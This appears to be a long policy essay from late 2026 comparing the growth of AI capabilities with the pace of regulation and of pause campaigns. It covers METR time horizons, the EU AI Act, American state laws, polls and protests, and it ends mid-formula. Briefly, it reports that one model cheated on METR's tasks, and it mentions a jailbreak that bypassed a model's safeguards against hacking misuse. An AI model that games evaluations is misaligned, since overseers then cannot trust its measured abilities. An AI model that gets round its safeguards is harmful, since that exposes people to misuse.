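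METR published its newest results on November 20 in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and this time horizon is doubling every 3.6 months (about 110 days). That doubling time falls between METR's January estimates for the periods since 2023 and since 2024. Growth is much faster than the original seven-month trend, but the new figure does not indicate that it sped up further during 2026.

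The Congress that Americans elected in November will sit for 24 months from January 2027. If the horizon doubles every d months, it will grow by a factor of 2^(24/d) in that time.

| Doubling time | Growth over one Congress | A one-week horizon becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 11 times | 11 working weeks |
| 4 months | 64 times | 64 working weeks, or about 15 months |
| 3.6 months | About 100 times | About two years |

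METR has no tasks long enough to test the figures in the last column, so they should not be read as a forecast. But the table shows why it is risky to draft a bill around what models can do on the first day of a Congress if the bill will take the full two years to pass.

### What the time horizon leaves out

METR's figures are least certain for the strongest models. Of the 31 tasks in the January set that take people eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and estimated the times for the rest. In June 2026, METR could not give OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a reliable horizon because the model cheated. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the model's horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those attempts out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

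Statisticians have also questioned whether each doubling of the time horizon reflects the same improvement in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for models as tasks that take thirty. A model could therefore go from three minutes to thirty with far less improvement than from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the growth since GPT-4 was easier than it looks on METR's chart. The usual assumption holds fairly well beyond half an hour, so this criticism applies less to the most recent part of the trend.

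ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested how errors in METR's estimates of how long tasks take humans would affect its results. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could more than double or halve the horizons themselves. The check could not rule out that METR happened to give the harder tasks to faster experts, in which case even the doubling time might be off.

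A larger problem is that most of METR's tasks have answers a computer can check. For the November update, METR's staff asked models to design AI evaluations that METR could use in its own research, and none of the designs was good enough. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 came closest, with a result the staff called borderline. A year earlier, every model had fallen clearly short. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

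*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons derived from METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google published about tasks inside their companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the real horizon was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The estimates from METR's chart were roughly nine hours and six hours, or 33 and 41 times as long. Naam had to infer those estimates from other benchmark scores, so the ratios are rough, but the conversion alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

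The time horizon is therefore a good guide to how quickly AI is improving at work with a clear test of success, but not to when AI could replace an office's staff. Its growth is more worrying for some risks than for others. Hacking, unlike running a hospital, is the kind of task on which models have improved fastest, because a hacker knows at once whether a break-in has worked.

### AI that speeds up AI research

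The pace could also change, because AI companies use their models to build the next ones. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervised the work. Anthropic used ratings from its own models to decide which work Claude had led, so the exact share is doubtful, but mislabelling could not easily produce such a large rise in six months.

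METR spent several months investigating Anthropic from the inside to estimate how much faster its models were improving. According to Cotra's (2026) summary of the findings in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the models improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the year before, and AI is probably the main reason the faster pace has continued. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the uncertainty range for this speedup as about 1.3 to 3 times.

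Cotra, who did not work on the investigation, explains why a doubling of overall AI progress implies a much larger increase in researchers' work. A model's ability depends on how much computing power is used to train it and how efficient the training methods are. AI mainly improves the methods, so if overall progress doubles while computing power grows as before, methods must be improving perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If both matter equally, progress depends on the square root of each, so making methods improve 2 to 3 times as fast with the same computing power for experiments takes 4 to 9 times as much work. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra raises her estimate to about 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own gain at about 12 times.

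Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Cotra's calculation also depends heavily on assuming that work and experiments matter equally. If experiments matter more, the same doubling requires a greater gain in researchers' work, which would be harder to believe.

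Fully automating AI research goes further than speeding it up. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in September and considered it a substantial advance on tasks with checkable results, but thought it unlikely that the model could do all of AI research by itself. A company that doubles its research speed with human researchers still in charge may not keep accelerating once it reaches the parts of the work that need their judgement.

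### Forecasts of different milestones

Published AI timelines run from next year to the middle of the century. Part of the reason is that forecasters are answering different questions.

| Forecast | When made | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts polled by the Forecasting Research Institute | April and May 2026 | AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 |
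| Superforecasters in the same poll | April and May 2026 | The same | 2047 |
| *METR Time Horizons* | Early 2026 | AGI | About 2029 |
| Mowshowitz, by simple extrapolation | November 2026 | AI fully able to improve itself | Within a year |
| Cotra, by simple extrapolation | November 2026 | Superintelligence | Within a year |

The Forecasting Research Institute published its poll in June 2026 as *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. The word "every" makes the milestone they considered demanding. If AI surpassed the best programmers in 2028 but the best trial lawyers only in 2045, the date would be 2045.

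The institute's medians also assume that the milestone arrives this century. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80 percent chance that it will, and that their median date if it does is 2050. Their overall chance of reaching it by 2050 is then 40 percent, so their median without the assumption would be later. The published dates therefore make the panel look slightly more confident of powerful AI than it was.

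*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, gives one of the shorter forecasts, with a median of three years to AGI. It predicts that growth in time horizons will slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies are already using a large part of their computing power for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Cotra and Mowshowitz reach their dates by assuming that each gain in research speed brings the next one sooner. Both call this a naive extrapolation of the present trend, and both can think of things that might interfere with it.

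The different milestones explain only part of the gap. A company could automate AI research in 2027 even if models took much longer to surpass doctors and lawyers. But a superintelligence would surpass lawyers too, almost by definition, so anyone who expects one next year disagrees with the panel. The panel answered before GPT-6 and before METR reported on Anthropic, which Mowshowitz thinks has moved many people towards earlier dates, so its medians may have shifted since the spring.

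A campaign to protect office workers can still reasonably use the panel's dates. A campaign to stop AI from improving itself beyond human control needs to know when AI research will be automated, and the evidence from Anthropic deserves more weight on that question than a poll about every profession.

### The European Union's slow law

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The draft regulated AI by its use, banning a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their behaviour, and setting strict rules for high-risk ones, such as hiring and credit decisions. It had no chapter on general-purpose models, so lawmakers added one during the negotiations. They reached agreement in December 2023, and the act entered into force in August 2024. On the seven-month doubling trend, time horizons grew about fiftyfold between April 2021 and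 August 2024.

The added chapter sets the compute threshold at 10^25 FLOPs. The law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than that poses a systemic risk, and its developer must then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard the model against theft.

As chips get cheaper, ordinary models start to cross the compute threshold, and regulators have to supervise many models that are no longer special. Leicht had the opposite complaint, that better methods let powerful models stay below the threshold. If such methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two thirds each year, an ability that first took 10^25 FLOPs would take about a ninth of that two years later.

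The drafters foresaw this, so they let the Commission change the threshold without a new act and designate a model below it as a systemic risk. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model is not a systemic risk. The threshold is out of date, but the duties attached to it still work if the Commission updates it.

The law's obligations for general-purpose models, which lawmakers added late, began on schedule in August 2025. The original rules for high-risk uses were due a year later, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, in most cases to December 2027 at the latest. The bodies writing the technical standards had fallen behind, and companies and several governments complained that the act would hold Europe back. With the postponement, companies could have more than six and a half years from the law's first proposal before they had to obey those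 rules. Better models did not cause the delay, because rules on how an employer may use AI to choose staff suit GPT-6 about as well as they suited the software of 2021.

### American orders and state laws

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was much faster. It used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to require companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold, and to share their safety test results. President Trump repealed the order less than fifteen months later, on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Few models, if any, had reached the threshold by then, so the order ended well before the threshold could become outdated.

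Both kinds of change have weakened controls on chip exports. In October 2022 the Commerce Department barred sales to China of powerful chips that could exchange data quickly with each other. Nvidia soon designed versions for the Chinese market that exchanged data just slowly enough to be legal. A year after the original rule, the department revised it to cover those versions, without a vote in Congress. In December 2025 Trump decided to let Nvidia sell China a more powerful chip than the ones the revised rule had blocked.

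With little federal law on AI, states wrote their own, and the industry asked Congress to stop them. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a large budget bill. Senators tried to save the moratorium by shortening it to five years, but the compromise failed. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it.

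California's law took two attempts. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to test them for catastrophic risks and be able to shut them down. Its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, introduced a narrower bill in January 2025, and Newsom signed it that September. Since January 2026, large developers have had to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents, and they may not punish employees who raise concerns. The law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a state department must advise the legislature every year on whether to change that definition. Encode, the youth group that Leicht holds up as an example to follow, was one of the sponsoring organisations.

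Trump tried to discourage state AI laws with an executive order on December 11, 2025. It set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over these laws and threatened to withhold federal broadband money. But a president cannot cancel a state law by order. Preemption requires an act of Congress or a court ruling. Little more than a week after the order, Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act, which resembles California's law and requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours. The act's main duties begin in January 2027.

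### The June 2026 export-control order

Export controls, an old tool, were the fastest means of governing AI. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that used them to bar foreigners from its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The ban covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, Kahn (2026) reported that night in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. Anthropic decided that it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone, and did so the same evening. Its older models stayed available.

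Officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Fable 5 was built on Mythos, and its safeguards were supposed to keep ordinary users from accessing Mythos's hacking abilities. In *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, Bracy relays reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had told the government about the jailbreak, and that Amodei then spent a day on tense calls with officials including Bessent and the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. A White House official told Politico that export controls were a last resort after hours of begging the company to cooperate.

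Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and that other companies' models could do much the same. It argued that no developer could release a new model under that standard. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted Congress to set out a fair and transparent procedure. Nearly 80 cybersecurity specialists asked the White House to lift the restriction because it took a useful tool away from people who defend computer systems. Al Carns, a British member of Parliament, complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that hospitals in his country were testing.

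The interruption was temporary. By September METR was comparing Mythos 5.2 with Fable 5.1, and Fable 5.2 is now available to the public. The order arrived within hours, but it restricted who could use two models and did not stop Anthropic from training their successors, so it was much weaker than the pause campaigners want.

The episode showed that the government already had the legal power to take a leading model away from hundreds of millions of people in an evening. As Fournes pointed out, the harder task for campaigners is to win something that lasts.

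### Congress before and after the midterms

In mid-September 2026, after warnings from inside the industry, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had several bills but no majority for any of them.

The broadest bill came from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would make developers of large frontier models publish their safety plans, as California does, and would displace state laws on AI development for three years. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wanted the Energy Department to test advanced models for dangers including loss of control. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed requiring a kill switch in powerful models and letting the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar were still drafting their bill. House Speaker Mike Johnson thought companies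 could slow down on their own if they wished, and Trump called the alarm a hoax.

Seven weeks later the Democrats won both houses. The next morning, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that they might end up with 56 senators and as many as 261 representatives, and that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. He did not think AI had decided many votes outside some local contests. The opportunity for legislation came mostly from voters' anger about other things. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) lists high prices, the conflict with Iran and corruption, alongside discontent with the administration's closeness to the technology industry.

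Trump can still veto whatever Congress passes, as Revell (2026) points out in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*. Overriding him takes two thirds of each house, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. To do that, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives even on Hashim's highest count. They would need four Republicans just to get past a Senate filibuster. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, welcomes this because he expects it to produce lighter rules.

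Hashim is more hopeful about a strong law. He predicts that a bill on frontier models will pass in the first months of 2027 and that Trump might even sign it. The journalist Casey Newton is warier, noting that after 2016 Congress argued for years about social media and never passed meaningful regulation, leaving that job mostly to judges and juries. A requirement to publish safety plans looks achievable in this Congress, since members of both parties have already proposed one. A halt to frontier development would have to get past a president who has opposed much weaker measures.

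The election has also changed the prospects for federal preemption of state AI laws. Rijo (2026), in *Democrats win Congress*, thinks the result has upended Republican plans for it. Smith and colleagues (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the patchwork of state rules to survive, possibly alongside a federal standard. A Democratic majority might still accept some preemption in exchange for a strong federal law, as Trahan's bill already proposes.

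Local voters acted faster than either chamber, approving more than 30 measures to restrict data centres on the day of the midterms. Goldman Sachs warned investors that short moratoriums could affect about 45 percent of the planned growth in American data centre capacity. The measures may slow AI development a little by making computing power scarcer and more expensive, but companies can build in other states or abroad, and none of the measures covers how companies use the data centres they already have.

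### Outdated numbers and closed windows

Leicht's warning that a movement will get stuck with outdated demands fits some of these measures much better than others.

| Measure | First proposed | In force | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | April 2021 | August 2024, in stages | Law stands, threshold dated, Commission sought delay for high-risk rules |
| Biden's executive order | – | October 2023 | Repealed January 2025 |
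| California's frontier law | January 2025, after a 2024 veto | January 2026 | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | Signed, not yet in force |
| Moratorium on state laws | May 2025 | Never | Removed by the Senate, July 2025 |
| Trump's order against state laws | – | December 2025 | State laws survive |
| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | – | June 2026 | Newer version on public sale |

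Only the European threshold and the first test for chip exports clearly fell behind the technology. Officials could correct both without new legislation, and they corrected the chip test within a year. A campaign can plan for this by demanding an agency with the authority to set and update the limits, instead of demanding a specific number. However, whoever controls the agency can also loosen the limits.

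Politics did more damage to these policies than technical change did. Biden's order ended because his party lost the election and he left office, and the chip restrictions loosened because the next president wanted to sell the chips. Neither loss shows that the policy had stopped making sense. The demand that companies report their largest training runs was as reasonable after the repeal as before it, and states soon required something similar. Campaigners who lose a policy this way can keep asking for it and wait for a more receptive government, but those whose threshold is out of date need to write a new one.

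The fastest measures came from presidents and their departments, with no mass movement behind them, and were also easy to undo. State laws took roughly a year or two and required much less of companies. So far they have survived one attempt in Congress to block them and one from the White House, probably in part because AI companies can tolerate having to publish a safety plan. No government has yet tried to keep a limit on frontier training in place for two years, so nobody knows whether a law that actually slowed the companies down would last as well.

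## How fast public concern and organising about AI are growing

Concern about AI, the priority people give it, membership of campaign groups and political results can grow at very different speeds. People who worry about AI may still vote on other issues, those who vote on AI may never join a campaign group, and the groups may never win anything. In the United States, concern about AI rose sharply in 2023 and has changed much less since. Groups that campaign for a pause started with almost no members and are still small.

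### Concern jumped in 2023

Every year since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked Americans how they feel about the increased use of AI in daily life. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) gives these results, in percent:

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | 37 | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
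| Equally concerned and excited | 45 | 46 | 36 | 38 | 38 | 37 |
| More excited than concerned | 18 | 15 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 9 |

Nearly all of the rise came between the surveys of December 2022 and summer 2023. OpenAI had released ChatGPT just before the first survey, and both GPT-4 and the open letter calling for a pause appeared before the second. Today's campaign groups were only beginning to form, so they cannot have caused much of the change. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, notes that Pew worded the question slightly differently in 2021, but that year's result hardly differs from the 2022 result.

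A 14-point change in about eight months is very fast compared with the change in public opinion on tobacco. The share of people who believed that smoking causes lung cancer barely moved between 1954 and 1966. But Pew's figure has not risen since 2023, even though AI has improved greatly.

Concern can also fall. The share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025, then rose to 39 percent in 2026, according to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). Among people under 30, who used to be less negative than older Americans, the share rose from 27 percent in 2024 to 47 percent in 2026. The share of people under 30 who expect AI to reduce the number of American jobs rose from 62 to 75 percent in one year.

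PauseAI UK expects concern to keep pace with the technology. In its model, the amount of evidence people need before they worry about superhuman AI follows a bell curve, and each advance persuades more of them. Pew's figures do not fit this well, since the share of people who were concerned was the same in 2026 as in 2023. However, Pew asked about AI in daily life, and worry about superhuman AI may have changed differently. Even if PauseAI UK is right about the bell curve, concern cannot grow exponentially for long, because once half the population is worried, the number can at most double.

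Worry about superhuman AI may already be past that point. Roser reports that in a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 38 percent of Americans were very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and another 35 percent were somewhat concerned. Elmore's critics in Berkeley had expected most people to find the idea ridiculous. The poll is good evidence that they don't, but weaker evidence that they think about it unprompted, since someone who had never thought about extinction before the survey could easily have said they were very or somewhat concerned.

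### Too fast for most people

In late September, the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research asked 2,140 adults about the pace of AI development, and 64 percent thought it too fast while 8 percent thought it too slow (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The interviews came weeks after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and Amodei called for a slower pace, so a reader might take the 64 percent as a response to those events.

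Earlier polls suggest otherwise. In January, 6 in 10 registered voters told Fox News pollsters that the use of AI was moving too quickly. The figure was 63 percent in February, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), and YouGov (2026) found 71 percent in May. These pollsters used different wording and samples, which could hide a real change of several points. YouGov repeats many of its questions, so it is better placed to detect a sudden change, and its September poll was headlined *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

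Democrats and Republicans may also be moving apart on AI. In YouGov's poll at the start of June, 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In AP-NORC's September poll, the figures were 76 and 54 percent. The change of pollster could explain part of the wider gap, but YouGov also found in September that 53 percent of Democrats and only 29 percent of Republicans considered AI's risks very serious. President Trump had spent the month arguing against a slowdown, and voters often follow their party's leader. A pause could not pass the new Congress without Republican votes.

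Labow reports that about 8 in 10 adults, including similar shares of Republicans and Democrats, want the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse*, which describes a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, reports that even among people who expected AI to be very good for the country, 43 percent thought the government had done too little to regulate it.

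American opinion is a poor guide to opinion elsewhere. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that Gallup polled 37 countries and found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of them. A movement that needs a treaty will have to win over some of those countries, and it cannot assume that people there already share Americans' worry about AI.

### Whether AI outranks abortion and guns

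Elmore writes that by mid-2026 Americans ranked the danger from AI above abortion or guns as an issue. None of the polls above can confirm this. AP-NORC, for example, asked people which goals mattered within AI policy, so a respondent could call human control of AI extremely important without ranking it above inflation or health care.

A ranking of this kind could also be accurate but of little use to a politician. Suppose 100 voters each rank ten issues, and all of them place AI fifth. Ten of them place abortion first, and the other ninety place it seventh. Abortion's average position is then 6.4, so AI outranks it, but ten people will choose a candidate because of abortion and nobody will because of AI. Guns have worked much like this in American politics for decades. The National Rifle Association was powerful because its members voted on the issue, even though most Americans cared more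 about other things.

A better test of public concern is what people would give up. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which 37 percent supported a new data centre in their area and 28 percent opposed it. Support fell to 23 percent if the data centre would add $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12 percent at $50 a month. The biggest concern was higher electricity costs for 29 percent, blackouts for 24 percent and job losses for 21 percent. People evidently care about AI when it costs them money, but a campaign for an international treaty can't appeal to a similar increase in monthly bills.

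Distrust of politicians may lower AI's priority further, because voters who expect both candidates to handle it badly have little reason to choose between them on that issue. In AP-NORC's poll, 39 percent trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, and the Democrats led the Republicans among the rest by only two points. Fox News found that 63 percent of voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, barely changed since 2023. The political scientist Matt Levendusky, who worked on the Annenberg survey, sees an opportunity for whichever party can persuade people that it has the right approach.

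### AI in the midterm campaign

AI became an issue in the 2026 midterms, mainly through data centres. A month before the vote, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that data centres had become prominent in major races. They had already featured in a 2025 race in Virginia, the state with the most data centres, where the Democrat John McAuliff won a Republican-held seat in the House of Delegates after campaigning heavily against their spread.

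Few people seem to have voted for a member of Congress because of AI itself, as Hashim concluded the morning after the election. Two thirds of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but many of them presumably disapproved of him anyway. AI was therefore probably still a minor issue in 2026, though a larger one than in any earlier American election.

### How many people turn up

Protest attendance is the clearest public measure of organising, but it is rough because organisers tend to overcount and reporters tend to guess.

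| Date | Event | Reported attendance |
|---|---|---|
| Before mid-2025 | Largest PauseAI UK protest up to then | Under 50 |
| February 28, 2026 | March in London | About 300 |
| March 21, 2026 | Stop the AI Race march, San Francisco | 150 to 200 |
| July 11, 2026 | Stop the AI Race march, San Francisco | From over 100 to about 400 |
| September 17, 2026 | Stop the AI Race rally, San Francisco | About two dozen |
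| October 20, 2026 | National walkout, 50 cities and campuses | Two dozen at OpenAI, dozens at one New York college |
| November 11, 2026 | Rally against AI in schools, New York | About 50 |

A march in London went past the offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta. PauseAI (2026) called it the largest protest ever to focus on AI. PauseAI UK organised it with Pull the Plug, a new group concerned with the harms AI already causes. PauseAI UK says each group brought about half the marchers.

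Three weeks later, Stop the AI Race held its first San Francisco march. *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history*, by one of the speakers, describes a crowd made up mostly of people who already thought AI was quite likely to kill everyone but had mostly stayed away from earlier protests. Despite the flyers, nearly everyone came because they knew someone else who was going. McAdam found something similar about Freedom Summer volunteers.

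It also suggests two very different futures. A group that recruits through friends can keep growing as each newcomer brings other friends. But much of the growth so far may have come from getting people who were already convinced to turn out. The Bay Area has unusually many such people, but their number is limited, so growth could slow. The speaker noticed that far more people were enjoying a sunny Saturday in Dolores Park, where the march ended, than had marched.

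Sloan (2026), in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, puts the crowd at the July march in the low hundreds. Stop the AI Race's September rally, outside a technology conference, was much smaller, although Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, reports that it took place on a Thursday morning, when most people are at work. The rally came nine days after Coxon's resignation, at the height of public attention to the danger. It was a chance to see whether sudden alarm would bring many people out without much preparation, and in this case it did not.

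### Doubling every seven months

PauseAI UK estimates that attendance at its protests has doubled about every seven months, though it calls the trend very rough. If the trend continued from 300 people in February 2026, a London march would draw about 3,200 people after two years and about 35,000 after four. Matching the roughly one million people who marched for a nuclear freeze in 1982 would take nearly twelve doublings, or until the end of 2032.

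| Attendance doubles every | After two years | After four years | One million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3,200 | 35,000 | Late 2032 |
| 12 months | 1,200 | 4,800 | Late 2037 |

The estimate depends on a handful of protests, and mostly on one of them. Going from 50 people to 300 takes about two and a half doublings, or 18 months at the claimed rate. But half of the 300 came with Pull the Plug. If PauseAI UK's own contribution grew from 50 to 150 over those 18 months, it doubled about every eleven months. Building a coalition is a good way to enlarge a protest, but each further doubling would require a larger partner than the last.

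Uncertain crowd counts make growth even harder to measure. Estimates for July's march in San Francisco range from just over 100 people to about 400, a fourfold difference. Growth of that size would take fourteen months at the claimed rate, so an observer could find rapid growth or none between March and July, depending on which report they used.

PauseAI UK intended its next big London protest to be at least twice the size of the last. A march of 1,000 people by March 2027 would keep it on its growth trend, while another march of 300 would be strong evidence that the trend has ended. Even if the movement stayed on that trend, it would have only a few thousand marchers in early 2028, far fewer than da Rui and Fournes hope for.

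### The October walkout

Irreplaceable, which organised the national walkout of October 20, grew by recruiting partner organisations. Climate activists and leaders of unions and civil rights groups launched it in August, according to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026), and within about two months it had arranged rallies in 50 cities and on college campuses. PauseAI had taken three years to build groups in more than 15 countries. Irreplaceable could move faster because most of its 18 partners, among them the Women's March and Food & Water Watch, already had staff, mailing lists and members.

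Turnout was modest where reporters counted it. About two dozen people gathered outside OpenAI's San Francisco office. Dozens of students walked out at the State University of New York's Purchase campus, according to News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026). If each of the 50 sites drew between 25 and 100 people, the national total was between 1,250 and 5,000. That would still be several times more than any march for AI safety has drawn, though spread across 50 sites.

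Other causes draw far more people. In September, organisers of a walkout against immigration enforcement said students at more than 200 schools had taken part in Colorado alone, according to KUNC's *Colorado students across the state walk out of school to protest ICE* (2026). The No Kings protests against President Trump drew about 5 million people in June 2025 and over 7 million that October, according to Education International's *No Kings* (2025). Education International's American member unions helped organise the October protests, so its count may be too high, but even a tenth of it would be far more than any protest about AI has drawn.

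The No Kings protests are also a reason not to take the doubling table too seriously. Large unions and existing anti-Trump groups brought out millions on the first day because their members already agreed on whom they opposed, so the protests did not have to grow from 300 people. Irreplaceable appears to be attempting something similar with its partners, but most of their members have not turned out so far.

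Far more people are concerned about AI than are organising around it. The 38 percent of adults who are very concerned about human survival amount to about 100 million people. By the highest estimate, the walkout drew about one participant for every 20,000 of them. Optimists can see the rest as potential recruits, although most have had at least three years to hear about AI's dangers and have not joined a protest.

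### What the protesters want

The walkout's demand was a freeze on AI development, which sounds close to PauseAI's. The participants had more varied aims. At the rally outside OpenAI, one sign read "Water For People, Not Data Centers". Students at Purchase talked about entry-level coding jobs and classmates who could no longer write an essay without help.

Protesters at universities have raised similar concerns. ThePrint's *Northeastern, Columbia and more* (2026) described growing opposition in May to campus surveillance and to the use of AI in grading and lesson planning. In November, a coalition of parents' and education groups rallied outside Google's offices in New York because Google planned to turn off search for schools that refused its AI features. Pak (2026), in *New Yorkers protest Google's "A.i." policies for schools*, counted about 50 people and mentioned similar rallies in Chicago,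 Boulder and Durham the same day.

Leicht predicted that a movement against AI would drift towards such causes. PauseAI UK treats them as a way into the movement, on the theory that someone who joins because they fear for their job may stay because they become concerned about the risk of extinction. That surely happens to some people, but a student worried about finding work might be satisfied with a hiring subsidy.

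### Victories over data centres

Campaigns against data centres have won more than any other part of the opposition to AI, and were winning well before the midterms. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks local opposition, identified 142 groups in 24 states. It counted $64 billion in projects that opponents had helped to block or delay between May 2024 and March 2025. Local residents with no ties to AI research organised most of these groups, usually over water, noise or electricity bills.

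Their victories have been local. In August 2025, Tucson's city council voted unanimously against a large data centre after residents packed public meetings, but the developer continued the project outside the city limits. Two months later, Microsoft dropped a site in Caledonia, Wisconsin, because of local opposition, then began looking for another nearby. The measures voters approved on the day of the midterms cover a wider area, but any shortage of computing power they cause would also affect companies that merely run existing models for hospitals and offices.

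A company can also meet these complaints without slowing down. In January 2026, Microsoft promised to pay enough for its electricity that its data centres would not raise residents' bills. If most companies made and kept the same promise, they would remove the complaint that people in Politico's poll chose most often. They could easily afford to, because electricity is a small part of the cost of a data centre full of AI chips.

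Campaigners have had less success with rules for frontier AI, though their successes include Encode's part in California's law. In August 2025, more than 60 British politicians signed an open letter from PauseAI UK accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without first letting the British government's AI Security Institute test it. A couple of months after the letter, the institute got early access to Gemini 3 Pro.

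Google may have intended to provide that access anyway, and nothing obliges it to do so again. Still, the letter is the best evidence that a small campaign group has influenced how a frontier company behaves. The effort took a few months. PauseAI UK was then running on roughly £100,000 a year and had never gathered 100 people in the street, but the signatures of 60 politicians mattered far more than the number of protesters.

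### Growth in the right place

Many Americans changed their minds about AI in roughly eight months, before the campaigns had properly started. Getting them to act has taken longer, although people who think movements are too slow often assume that changing minds takes the most time. Faster AI progress has not solved this problem, and in the three and a half years since the open letter, campaigns have drawn crowds in the hundreds.

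Organising can still help. Because worry about AI is widespread, a legislator who backs a strict rule has little reason to fear the public. But although eight in ten Americans want AI kept under human control, a legislator who hears from nobody about it can safely leave the subject to the companies' lobbyists. A group with a few hundred active members can make the worry visible by writing letters and requesting meetings.

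Some evidence also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Opposition has grown fastest where AI already affects people's electricity bills, classrooms and job searches, and local officials have often responded within a year or two. In September, New York City's public schools banned students through eighth grade from using generative AI. But town councils and school boards don't decide whether a company trains a more powerful model.

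## What follows when nobody knows how much time there is

Campaigners must decide how to spend their money before they can know how long they have. They can still work out how much depends on each of the two unknowns, movement time and available time, and which kinds of work would be useful across most of the plausible range.

### The race as a calculation

The following model is an illustration, and its inputs are rough assumptions. Suppose that movement time and available time are independent, so that learning one would reveal nothing about the other. Suppose also that each is lognormal, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. A movement is then exactly as likely to need more than twice its median time as to need less than half of it. The chance that the movement wins before its time runs out is

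P = Φ( ln(A / M) / √(0.6² + 0.9²) )

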